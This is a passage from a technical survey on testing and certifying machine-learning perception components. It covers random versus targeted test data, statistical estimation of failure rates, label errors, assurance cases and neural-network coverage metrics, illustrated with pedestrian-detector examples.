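However, the nine small subdomains in the example together account for only one use in 1,000. Structured tests easily find a failure in one of them, but repairing it makes little difference to how often the program fails. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) therefore compares methods by how reliable the program is after developers have repaired everything the tests exposed, rather than by the chance of finding a failure. By this measure, a method that finds many trivial faults can rank below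 one that finds a single important fault.

They found that neither approach is better in general. Searching for faults works well if the tester's assumptions about the faults are true, while testing according to the operational profile tends to find the most frequent failures first. They acknowledge that their measure covers how often failures occur but not how much harm the failures do. This is a serious omission for a pedestrian detector, because a rare failure at 15 metres matters more than a frequent one at 100 metres. A team could apply the analysis separately to the dangerous failures.

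### How much more a structured test may cost

A structured test usually takes longer to produce than a random one, because someone has to analyse the program or look for a suitable input. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much longer it can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

In Böhme and Paul's model, the inputs fall into k groups, and the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or reveal none. A random test takes one unit of time and is more likely to land in a large group than a small one. An ideal structured tester picks a new group every time, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. Böhme and Paul measure progress by the share of all inputs that belong to groups with at least one test. They call this share the degree of confidence, which is unrelated to the confidence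 level of a statistical estimate.

Structured testing reaches new inputs at a constant rate, while random testing slows down as more of its tests land in groups it has already reached. With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing has reached 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time and structured testing 40%. Both have reached 80% after 160 units. After 200 units, structured testing has reached all of the inputs and random testing 87%.

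For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper limit on the cost of a structured test. To reach confidence x sooner than random testing, it must satisfy

c < 1 / (e·x·(1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718. For 90% confidence, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a structured one must take less than 41. For 99%, the limit rises to 37, because random testing takes a long time to reach the last few groups.

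A structured test that meets this limit may still be too slow to beat random testing. If there are many groups of equal size, the actual break-even time for 90% confidence is −ln(0.1)/0.9, or about 2.6. In Böhme and Paul's simulations with 1,000 groups and four distributions of group size, the break-even time for 99% confidence never exceeded 7, far below the limit of 37.

The result changes if the goal is to find as many different errors as possible in a fixed time. In one simulation, a few groups of inputs were huge and many were tiny. Random testing found fewer than three of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, so structured testing could take 100 times as long per test and still find at least as many in the same total time. Random testing found so few because most of the errors were in the tiny groups, which random tests seldom reach.

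The model also assumes that the set of possible inputs is finite, that a failing input always fails, that every structured test takes the same time, and that the structured tester never visits a group twice. Böhme and Paul point out that real methods are less effective than the ideal one in their model, so their tests would have to be even quicker. In practice, the time per test also tends to rise during testing, as the remaining gaps become harder to fill.

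### Starting at random and then switching

Böhme and Paul use the same reasoning to combine the two methods. Random testing makes fast progress at first, so the tester begins with it and records how often it reaches a new group. When the expected time to reach the next new group exceeds c, the tester switches to structured tests for the remaining groups.

If all groups are equally likely and random tests have reached j of them, the next test reaches a new one with probability 1 − j/k. Reaching a new group therefore takes 1/(1 − j/k) random tests on average, which exceeds c once j is greater than k(1 − 1/c). With 1,000 groups and c = 5, the tester should switch to structured tests after reaching 800 groups. Random testing reaches those in about 1,600 units of time, and structured tests reach the other 200 in another 1,000, about 2,600 in total. Structured testing alone would take 5,000 units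 and random testing alone about 7,500.

Böhme and Paul prove that, on average, the combined strategy is never slower than either method alone, provided that switching takes no time and the tester knows c. In practice, the tester has to estimate the switching point by fitting a curve to the progress so far. In the simulations, the strategy performed better than both methods for three of the four distributions of group size and close to the better of the two for the fourth.

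The groups don't have to be defined by errors, so a team could use this strategy to collect images. The team would start by labelling random frames from ordinary drives and counting how many show a combination of conditions that is not yet in the dataset. If a staged or specially selected image costs 20 times as much as a random frame, the team should switch to those images when fewer than one random frame in 20 adds a new combination. The proof does not cover this case exactly, because one image can fill many cells of a coverage grid, but the rule is still sensible.

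### What carries over to learned components

A tester can draw inputs uniformly from all possible ones for a program that adds two numbers, but drawing uniformly from all possible camera images would produce coloured static. Random testing of a perception component therefore means sampling from real or simulated scenes, ideally according to the operational profile. Rare conditions will be rare in such a sample, and theory suggests that structured testing is most useful in this situation.

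In SMIRK's internal tests, for example, partly visible pedestrians appeared in only about 0.6% of images but accounted for nearly nine in ten of the detector's misses. If every image counts as one independent test, 100 random images have a 13% chance of containing a miss. Ten images of partly visible pedestrians have a 91% chance, and it would take about 1,800 random images to match that. The SMIRK team had listed partial visibility in its data requirements before testing, so engineers could have acted on this suspicion. However, the calculation uses a weakness that the tests confirmed, and a team would also have suspicions that tests did not confirm.

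The assumption that groups are uniform does not hold for machine-learning components. Even among partly visible pedestrians, SMIRK's detector found 78%, so a single test would most likely have passed. This undermines Böhme and Paul's figures, which assume that one test shows whether a whole group passes or fails. It is less of a problem for Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion, which requires only that failures be much more common in some subdomains than in others. A team that collects images by subdomain should therefore take at least 10 or 20 from each subdomain where it suspects frequent failures.

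The formulas also assume that tests are independent, which is doubtful. A hundred consecutive video frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one test than to 100, so the formulas overstate what testing on such a dataset can find. Counting scenes or drives instead of frames would be more realistic for both random and structured datasets.

Costs differ even more. In Böhme and Paul's model, the additional cost of a structured test comes from analysing the program. For images, the main costs are recording and labelling. Suppose labelling an image costs €5 however the team chose it. Searching old recordings for foggy scenes might add €1 per image, which makes c = 1.2. Sending out a car and crew to wait for fog might add €45, which makes c = 10. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, by Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, describes collecting enough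 real driving data as slow, dependent on chance and risky. In a simulator, by contrast, a foggy image costs about as much as any other, so c is close to 1 and cost gives little reason to prefer random testing. The figure of 4.1 should not be used as a threshold for images, but it is worth working out c for each way of obtaining them.

The theory was also developed for programs that rarely fail. Hamlet and Taylor criticised Duran and Ntafos for simulating programs with an average failure rate of 4%, which is much too high for released software. A failure rate of a few per cent is normal for a learned component. The stop-sign recogniser, for example, missed 3.33% of signs in unaltered images. At a failure rate of 3%, 100 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, so nearly any method would find one.

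It is more useful to ask which faults the tests would expose. Suppose the detector fails on 3% of images, 2.9% because of very small pedestrians and 0.1% because of reflections on wet roads. The 100 random tests will almost certainly include a small pedestrian that the detector misses, but have less than a 10% chance of including a failure caused by reflections. The formula for random testing still works if θ is the failure rate due to one fault instead of the overall rate. A team can use it to work out which faults a random sample of a given size would probably miss, and reserve its targeted images for those.

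Repairs are harder to fit into the theory. Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as the set of failing inputs that a particular change to the program removes, and most analyses assume that the change causes no new failures. Programmers can often come close to meeting this assumption by changing a single line. But retraining a network changes its behaviour everywhere, so a version that does better in fog may do worse in sunshine. The failure rates that guided the last round of targeted collection may then be out of date, and the team has to sample again from conditions that the old version handled well.

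## Estimating a failure rate from random and targeted data

Before releasing a pedestrian detector, a manufacturer needs to estimate how often it will fail in use. This requires a sample that represents real use, or one that differs from it in ways the manufacturer can correct for.

### How many random tests are enough

If a detector fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a team needs so many tests that a detector with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

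n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 tests without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure show that the rate is below 3/n. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 tests, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The team should choose the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps adding tests until the result looks good, its chance of approving an inadequate detector rises above 5%.

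A detector has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails on 1 input in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. Even the permitted rate may be too high. If a car meets 100 pedestrians a day, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 means one miss every 100 days, or 100 misses a day in a fleet of 10,000 cars.

The same formula gives the chance that a random sample includes a rare condition. A random sample of 30,000 images has a 95% chance of including at least one image of a condition that occurs once in 10,000. The team would need about a million images to get 100 of that condition, the same number as in the fog example.

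Less demanding requirements need fewer tests, but still more than many developers use. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV Austria and its research partners audit machine-learning systems. In one example, a classifier must be more than 90% accurate. If it gets 94 of 100 random inputs right, the evidence is too weak, because a classifier with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 12% of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, the observed accuracy is the same, but that chance falls to 3%, and the classifier passes at the usual 5% level. The paper lists test sets that are too small among the typical mistakes in this field.

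They also recommend a correction when a team tests several requirements. With 20 requirements, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly passing at least one can reach 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps that chance to at most 5% but doubles the number of failure-free tests needed for each requirement. The correction is unnecessary if the detector must pass all 20 tests for approval, because a detector that falls short on any requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that requirement's test. It matters if someone will rely on individual results, for example by allowing the detector to operate only in the conditions it passed. Testing successive versions creates a similar problem. If a manufacturer tests ten inadequate versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%.

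### Weighting targeted data

In the fog example, the detector missed 4% of pedestrians without fog and 30% in fog. Over the enlarged dataset it missed 6.4%, but fog made up 9% of that dataset. If fog makes up only 2% of operation, the estimated miss rate in use is

0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 30% = 4.52%.

Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. Its variance is

Σ w² r(1 − r) / n,

where w is each condition's share of operation, r the miss rate measured in it and n the number of test images. Here the standard error is 0.61 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3% to 5.7%. A random sample of 1,100 images, with about 22 in fog, would have a standard error of 0.63 points. The 100 fog images therefore did almost nothing for the overall estimate, because 98% of the variance comes from the images without fog. They were worth collecting because they showed how badly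 the detector does in fog.

The estimate also depends on knowing the operational profile. If the share of fog could be between 1% and 5%, the miss rate could be between 4.3% and 5.3%, even if both measured rates were exact. More test images would not narrow this range, though weather records might. The fog images must also represent the fog that cars will drive through. If a crew took all 100 on one misty morning, the 30% miss rate applies only to that morning's conditions.

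Step 3 of Sahu and Carlan's process creates a problem that weighting cannot fix. Suppose the team keeps only the 30 fog images on which the detector failed. The measured miss rate in fog is then 100%, and the weighted total rises to 5.92%. Weights can correct for unequal chances of selection, but the images that the detector handled correctly had no chance of staying in the dataset. A team that filters its data should at least record how many images it collected in each condition and how many of those the detector failed on.

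### Selecting the images that look suspicious

A team can also give every image its own chance of selection. Suppose it has 10,000 unlabelled frames from ordinary driving and can label only 200. The detector has low confidence on 1,000 of the frames and high confidence on the other 9,000. Unknown to the team, it fails on 300 of the low-confidence frames and nine of the others, so its failure rate is 3.09%.

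If the team draws uncertain frames more often, it will find more failures, but their plain average will be too high. *DeepSample* describes the standard correction, which divides each failure by its chance of selection:

estimate = (1 / nN) Σ z / π.

Here N is the number of frames in the pool, n the number of draws, z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the frame's probability of selection in a single draw. The results depend on how strongly the team favours the uncertain frames:

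| Chance of drawing an uncertain frame, relative to a confident one | Expected failures in 200 draws | Standard error | Effect of one failure on a confident frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 1.22 points | +0.5 points |
| 9 times | 30 | 0.58 points | +0.9 points |
| 100 times | 55 | 0.78 points | +5.5 points |

With a ratio of nine, the estimate is as precise as one from about 900 random labels. Without the correction, the estimate would be 15% instead of 3%. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) also warns about this bias. With a ratio of 100, the team finds more failures but gets a worse estimate. It usually draws no failures from the confident frames and slightly underestimates the rate. About once in 60 attempts it draws one, and the estimate jumps by more than five percentage points.

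The experiments in *DeepSample* showed the same pattern. With 200 labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random sampling found about 15 errors, while selecting images in proportion to the network's uncertainty found about 70 and estimated accuracy about as well. A two-stage version, which first chose a group of images and then an image within it, occasionally produced estimates that were far off when the network was confident but wrong. In some cases it did better with 50 labels than with 800. DeepEST, an earlier method by Guerriero and colleagues, found the most errors, about 80, but gave less accurate estimates.

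Combining weights with strata can limit such jumps. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the inputs into groups, give each group its proportional share of the labels, and favour suspicious inputs only within a group. They measure efficiency as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of their method, so a value of 9 means that random sampling would need about nine times as many labels for the same precision.

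| Test data | Labels | Groups only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer records | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Company data with 0.44% errors | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

On the cancer records, weights alone did worse than random sampling because the classifier's scores were a poor guide to its errors. With 80 labels on another set of digits, however, weights alone did better than the combination, reaching 3.44 compared with 2.20. These results come from selected settings, and a team with no labels to tune on might choose worse groups or weights.

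Another recent method uses a second model to label the whole pool cheaply. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, don't trust these labels as they stand, since that would bias the estimate. They use them to check whether the sample happened to be unusually hard or easy. With a random sample, the correction is

estimate = failure rate in the sample − λ × (second model's rate in the sample − second model's rate in the pool).

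Suppose people label 200 frames and find that the detector fails on 4% of them. It fails on 6% of the same frames according to the second model's labels, but on only 5% of the pool. The sample was apparently harder than the pool, so with λ = 1 the correction subtracts the one-point difference, and the estimate falls to 3%. The correction can reduce the variance of the estimate more when the two kinds of label give more strongly correlated results. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best choice of λ, the reduction is 64%. With λ = 1 and similar variance in both sets of results, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate only if the correlation is above 0.5, and increases it if the correlation is lower.

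Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also choose which inputs people should label. They reserve a small part of the selection probability for uniform sampling so that every remaining input has some chance of being chosen. In their experiments on tabular and image data, the method estimated error rates more accurately than existing methods and needed fewer labels for reliable confidence intervals.

All these methods estimate the failure rate on the pool. If the recordings contain no fog, neither clever selection nor a second model will show how the detector performs in fog.

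### Frames from the same drive

The calculations so far treat every image as an independent test, which neighbouring video frames are not. If a dataset contains n frames, with m from each drive, and failures within a drive have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent frames with the same information is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 100 frames from each of 100 drives and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive, the 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 198 independent ones. If no frame shows a failure, a team that ignored the correlation would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The correct limit is about 1.5%.

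Labelling more frames from the same drives would add almost no information, because the total could never exceed that of 200 independent frames. Ten frames per drive would already provide as much information as 182 independent frames, at a tenth of the labelling cost. The team should therefore spend its money on more drives. The relevant correlation is between failures rather than images, so the team can estimate it from test results by checking whether failures cluster in a few drives. If there are no failures, the team has to assume a value, and a cautious team would count each drive as one observation.

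### Wrong labels and evidence from outside the test

Label errors matter more as the permitted failure rate falls. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. The manufacturer must show with 99.99% confidence that the component misses a sign without raising a warning in at most 0.2% of cases. With 100,000 correctly labelled images of stop signs, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the limit falls to 64.

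This calculation assumes that every wrong label hides a real failure. That is pessimistic, but assuming that label errors and network errors are unrelated would be too optimistic, because images that confuse annotators often confuse the network too. Under the pessimistic assumption, no dataset is large enough to show a failure rate below the label error rate. To demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a team would need fewer than 1 wrong label in 10,000.

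*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes software that flags suspicious labels for people to check and documents the steps so that an assessor can repeat them. People should also check images on which the component seems to have succeeded. Checking only the apparent failures would remove false alarms but leave in place the failures hidden by wrong labels.

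Kläs and colleagues also include evidence from outside the test. Leaving label errors aside, their formula is

P ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g),

where P is the probability of a dangerous miss, t the upper limit on the failure rate from testing, o the probability that the car is outside the operational design domain (ODD), d the share of misses that a runtime monitor catches, and g the share of uses outside the ODD that the car detects. They assume that the component always fails outside the ODD, because nobody can test it there representatively. For the stop-sign component, the upper limit that testing has to establish changes as follows:

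| Evidence included | With perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| The car is outside the ODD 0.05% of the time | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS detects about half of the uses outside the ODD | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above. The monitor more than offsets the risk of leaving the ODD, so a manufacturer might be able to justify a component that would fail on test results alone. Kläs and colleagues point out that earlier safety arguments lacked such a calculation, including the one for nn-dependability-kit, the toolbox that Sahu and Carlan use. That argument gave no mathematical basis for combining the toolbox's tests with its runtime monitor.

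The numbers in the example are invented, and some would be hard to obtain. The monitor's 30% is based on an assumed sample of about 200 misses, of which it caught 85. A good component produces few misses in random data. Targeted data would supply more, but the monitor might catch a different share of them. The probability of leaving the ODD comes partly from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues advise against giving credit in the calculation to monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, because there is no representative sample of such inputs to test them on. They name correlation between test images as another threat but don't include it.

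Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some systems require. To show a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a railway would need about 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or 3,400 years with one train. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines statistical tests with redundancy. The researchers estimate an upper limit for the error probability of a network that detects obstacles in front of freight trains without staff on board, then calculate the hazard rate of a system with three detection subsystems, each with two channels. The system accepts a result only if all three subsystems agree and otherwise switches to a safe state. They conclude that cameras alone could meet the hazard-rate limit for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

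The result depends on the subsystems failing independently. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, all three would then miss only one obstacle in a billion. But if one obstacle in 100,000 stands in fog so thick that no camera can detect it, the combined miss rate is at least 10,000 times higher. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other types of sensor, such as radar, which would make shared failures less likely. With targeted data, a team could test all the subsystems in fog, glare and darkness and count how often they fail together.

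### When conditions change

A failure rate also goes out of date when the operational profile changes. If fog makes up 10% of driving in November instead of 2%, the miss rate in the example rises from 4.52% to 6.6% with the same detector. A team can recalculate the total without labelling new images if it has a separate rate for each condition. If it has only a single rate from a random sample and did not record the conditions, it has to collect and label a new sample.

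Reweighting works only while the failure rate within each condition stays the same. New kinds of vehicle or clothing, or an ageing camera, could change it. Kläs and colleagues handle this by letting the probability of leaving the ODD grow over time. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) proposes re-estimating accuracy from recordings made during operation, and favouring likely failures when choosing which recordings to label.

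### Whether certification requires random sampling

Schweighofer and colleagues want certification to be based on random sampling. The developer must define the application domain, including the sampling method, precisely enough for someone else to draw samples from it. The developer must also derive minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis and test on independent samples whether the system meets them. In one of their examples, a system inspects metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If it classifies 85% of the blue parts correctly but only 5% of the red ones, its accuracy is 69% on a random sample and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. A buyer who doesn't know which sample the developer used cannot interpret either figure.

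Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who also contributed to the TÜV Austria work, go further in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They call it meaningless to describe a test dataset as "sufficiently representative" unless it was drawn at random, after training, from a well-defined distribution. They compare testing on such data to randomised trials of medicines. They also reject fixed test datasets for certification, because information about them would eventually leak into training. By this standard, a collection of difficult images reused for every version, as Sahu and Carlan propose, could guide development but not certify the result.

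The argument is convincing as far as the failure rate is concerned, and random sampling also picks up conditions that nobody thought to list.

Sahu and Carlan argue that test datasets may represent critical scenarios poorly, and that developers can hardly extrapolate from test results to the whole operational domain. Suppose a detector always misses children who run out from between parked cars, and that such children appear in one input in 100,000. The detector has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 random tests. If it passes, testers would correctly conclude that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the detector would still be unacceptable.

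Nessler and colleagues, who advocate random sampling, allow testers to draw more samples from critical regions, as long as they adapt the performance measures and justify this mathematically. A certifier could also set a separate requirement for children near parked cars and test it on a random sample of such scenes. Either way, someone has to identify the critical regions first, which is the purpose of Sahu and Carlan's defect classes. Nessler and colleagues also concede that random tests do not measure resistance to deliberate attacks, and that differences between the training data and the conditions of use remain an unsolved problem for certification.

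Advocates of targeted data can also question whether random sampling is possible on the road. A car manufacturer samples from recordings of routes, seasons and drivers that it chose itself, because nobody has a list of all future encounters between cars and pedestrians from which to draw at random, as a factory can from all the parts it produces. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that people will interpret a written definition of the domain somewhat differently, and rely on how an "average informed user" would understand it. A 95% confidence level accounts for chance variation in sampling from the recordings, but not for differences between those recordings and the roads on which customers will drive.

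## Experiments on whether dataset scores predict the faults found

People have to label test images before anyone can count failures, whether the team recorded the images at random or sought out conditions such as fog. It would help to know how thorough a dataset is before labelling it. Researchers have proposed scores that can be calculated from unlabelled images, usually using the network under test, and Sahu and Carlan use one as a data metric. Such a score is worth using only if datasets with higher scores expose more faults.

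### Neuron coverage in a network of six neurons

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests execute. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test image activates. A neuron is a small calculation inside the network, and it counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold.

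Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example network that is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1. Three neurons process the pixels, and three more process the results:

- A = max(0, 4x₁ + x₂)
- B = max(0, −2x₂)
- C = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- D = max(0, 2A − 7B + C)
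- E = max(0, 3A + 6B − 5C)
- F = max(0, −A + 4B + 9C)

| Image (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, the first image activates four of the six neurons (67%), and the two images together activate five (83%). No dataset can activate the sixth, B, because that would require a pixel with negative brightness. A single image with pixels of 0.5 and 0.9 activates the same five neurons, so one image is enough to reach the highest possible coverage.

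Neuron coverage is harder to achieve at higher activation thresholds. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold and have used values from 0.2 to 0.75. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

Later criteria look at the neurons in more detail. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several that come from a 2018 paper called *DeepGauge*:

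- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. If A ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 in training and k is 4, the two images reach two of A's four sections.
- **Boundary coverage** counts outputs outside the training range. A white image (1, 1) gives A = 5 and so crosses A's upper boundary.
- **Top-k coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image. For k = 1, the two images cover F and E, two of the three neurons in the second layer.

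Another group of criteria adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which engineers use for aircraft software. MC/DC requires tests in which changing one condition alone changes a decision. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) calls one version for networks sign-sign coverage. It requires pairs of images in which only one neuron in a layer switches on or off and a neuron in the next layer switches too. Between the two images above, C is the only neuron in the first layer to switch, and both E and F switch in the second, so the pair covers two of the nine connections between the layers.

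Sahu and Carlan used neuron k-projection coverage for stop signs. In this measure, neurons A, B and C form three pairs with four on-off combinations each, 12 in total. The two images cover five of them, and a completely black image would add two more. The other five can never occur, four because B is always inactive and one because C is active only when A is. A team that tried to cover all 12 would add a useless black image and search for combinations that no image can produce.

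*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six structural coverage criteria, which makes them easy to measure but not necessarily informative.

### Surprise, diversity and altered networks

Surprise adequacy measures how unfamiliar an image is to the network. The distance-based version measures how far a layer's outputs for the test image are from the nearest outputs for a training image. If the only training image were (1, 0), the first layer's outputs for the image (0, 1) would be √((4 − 1)² + (0 − 1)²) ≈ 3.2 away. A likelihood-based version estimates how probable the layer's outputs for the test image are, given the training data.

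Surprise coverage scores a whole dataset by dividing the range of surprise into intervals, for example 1,000, and counting how many contain at least one image. It rewards a spread of familiar and unfamiliar images rather than a large number of unfamiliar ones. The score also depends on the number of images, since 100 images can fill at most 100 of the 1,000 intervals.

Geometric diversity measures how much the images differ from one another. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, describe each image by features from VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs. If the rows of a matrix V hold the features of the images, the score is

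G = det(V Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, G falls to 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0. The calculation doesn't involve the network under test at all. It only works for sets with fewer images than features, however, so a team could use it to compare batches of a few hundred images but not to score a whole dataset of 10,000.

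In mutation testing, a tool makes many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, for example by shuffling the weights of one neuron or switching it off. The mutation score is the share of mutants that testers can distinguish from the original using the dataset. Testers count these mutants in several ways, which can give very different scores. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network recognises. One mutant gets the first two wrong and another gets all four wrong.

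- Both mutants fail on at least one image, so the plain score is 2/2 = 1.
- Counting by digit, the first mutant fails on two of the ten digits and the second on three, which gives 5/20 = 0.25.
- The average image exposes 75% of the mutants, so a score based on this average is 0.75.

### The case for neuron coverage and its critics

Neuron coverage soon appeared useful for testing self-driving cars. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which alters road images by adding rain or fog, blurring them or changing the brightness, and keeps alterations that activate new neurons. They used it to test three of the best networks from a public competition to predict steering angles. Combining alterations doubled neuron coverage on average, and DeepTest found thousands of cases in which a network steered differently when the alteration should have made little difference. Changes in coverage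 also correlated with changes in steering.

These results don't show that coverage helps find faults. Coverage correlated with steering, but a car should steer differently on a different road, so a change in steering is not necessarily an error. The thousands of errors may also be unrelated to coverage, because rain and blur can cause errors whether or not they activate new neurons.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the subject and discusses 19 empirical studies. One of the earliest, by Li and colleagues in 2019, found that datasets with high coverage exposed many errors mainly because they contained adversarial images, which are images altered to fool the network. On natural images, neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the share of wrong answers.

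Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of generating images to raise neuron coverage. They concluded that higher coverage may make the images less natural and the network's answers less evenly distributed among the classes, and they doubted that raising coverage was a meaningful goal. Yan and colleagues (2020) found that adding images that increase coverage does not necessarily make a network more robust. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion.

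More recent studies have not restored confidence in neuron coverage, though some support surprise coverage. In a 2024 study, Yan and colleagues compared datasets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial images, while criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Neuron coverage did rise when the images came from more classes, especially when the initial number of classes was small. A 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found that some coverage criteria correlate with errors, but that the correlations change with the size of the dataset and the kind of images. Guo and colleagues conclude that there is now serious doubt about whether structural coverage is a useful measure of adequacy.

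### From wrong answers to clusters of faults

Most of these studies counted wrong answers, though a single fault may produce many of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore cluster the misclassified images and treat each cluster as one fault. An algorithm groups similar images based on their VGG-16 features, true class and predicted class. For one network on MNIST, 8,055 errors on the training images and 1,215 on the test images formed 85 clusters. A dataset detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that fault's cluster.

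To check whether the images in a cluster share a cause, they added 85% of the cluster to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each of two networks. The retrained networks recognised about two thirds of the remaining images, all of which the original networks had got wrong, and 28% to 30% of the images in other clusters. This suggests that the clusters correspond to causes to some extent, but with considerable overlap. Some of the improvement may come from retraining alone, since a new training run usually changes which images a network gets wrong. They could have measured this effect by retraining without the extra images.

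They then drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's score with the number of faults it detected. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the lowest and highest correlation over the five sizes.

| Images and network | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage |
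|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (Cifar-10), 12-layer network | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| Digits (MNIST), LeNet-5 | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Digits (MNIST), LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.25 to 0.17 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST), LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.15 |

Geometric diversity correlated positively with the faults found every time. For neuron coverage, only two of the 20 correlations underlying the table were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

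However, a correlation of 0.3 is weak. Of two random sets of the same size, the more diverse one would expose more faults only about 60% of the time. With 60 sets, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.3 runs from about 0.05 to 0.5, so the consistency of the correlations across networks and set sizes is better evidence than any one of them.

The results may also be circular, because the diversity score and the clusters both rely on VGG-16 features. A set that is spread out in those features might cover more clusters of any kind, whether or not they represent faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this for two networks by clustering all the test images, including those the networks classified correctly. Sets that covered more of these clusters did not detect more faults. This makes circularity less likely, but repeating the experiment with clusters based on a different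 network's features would be more convincing.

In preliminary experiments that counted wrong answers, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count. The case for diversity therefore depends entirely on counting faults instead of failures. Counting faults is reasonable for a team that wants to discover problems, but it gives a cluster of harmless confusions the same weight as a cluster of missed pedestrians. It also treats a fault as detected if a single image from its cluster is found, although a developer who sees one failure may not recognise the pattern.

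### Predicting how many faults a dataset will detect

TEASMA, the method of Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, uses a dataset's score to predict the share of faults it will detect. A team runs the network on its labelled training data and groups the errors into clusters in the same way. It then draws many random subsets of different sizes, calculates each subset's score and the share of faults it detects, and fits a curve to the results. For a new, unlabelled dataset, the team calculates the score and reads the expected share of faults off the curve. If the share is high enough, people label the images.

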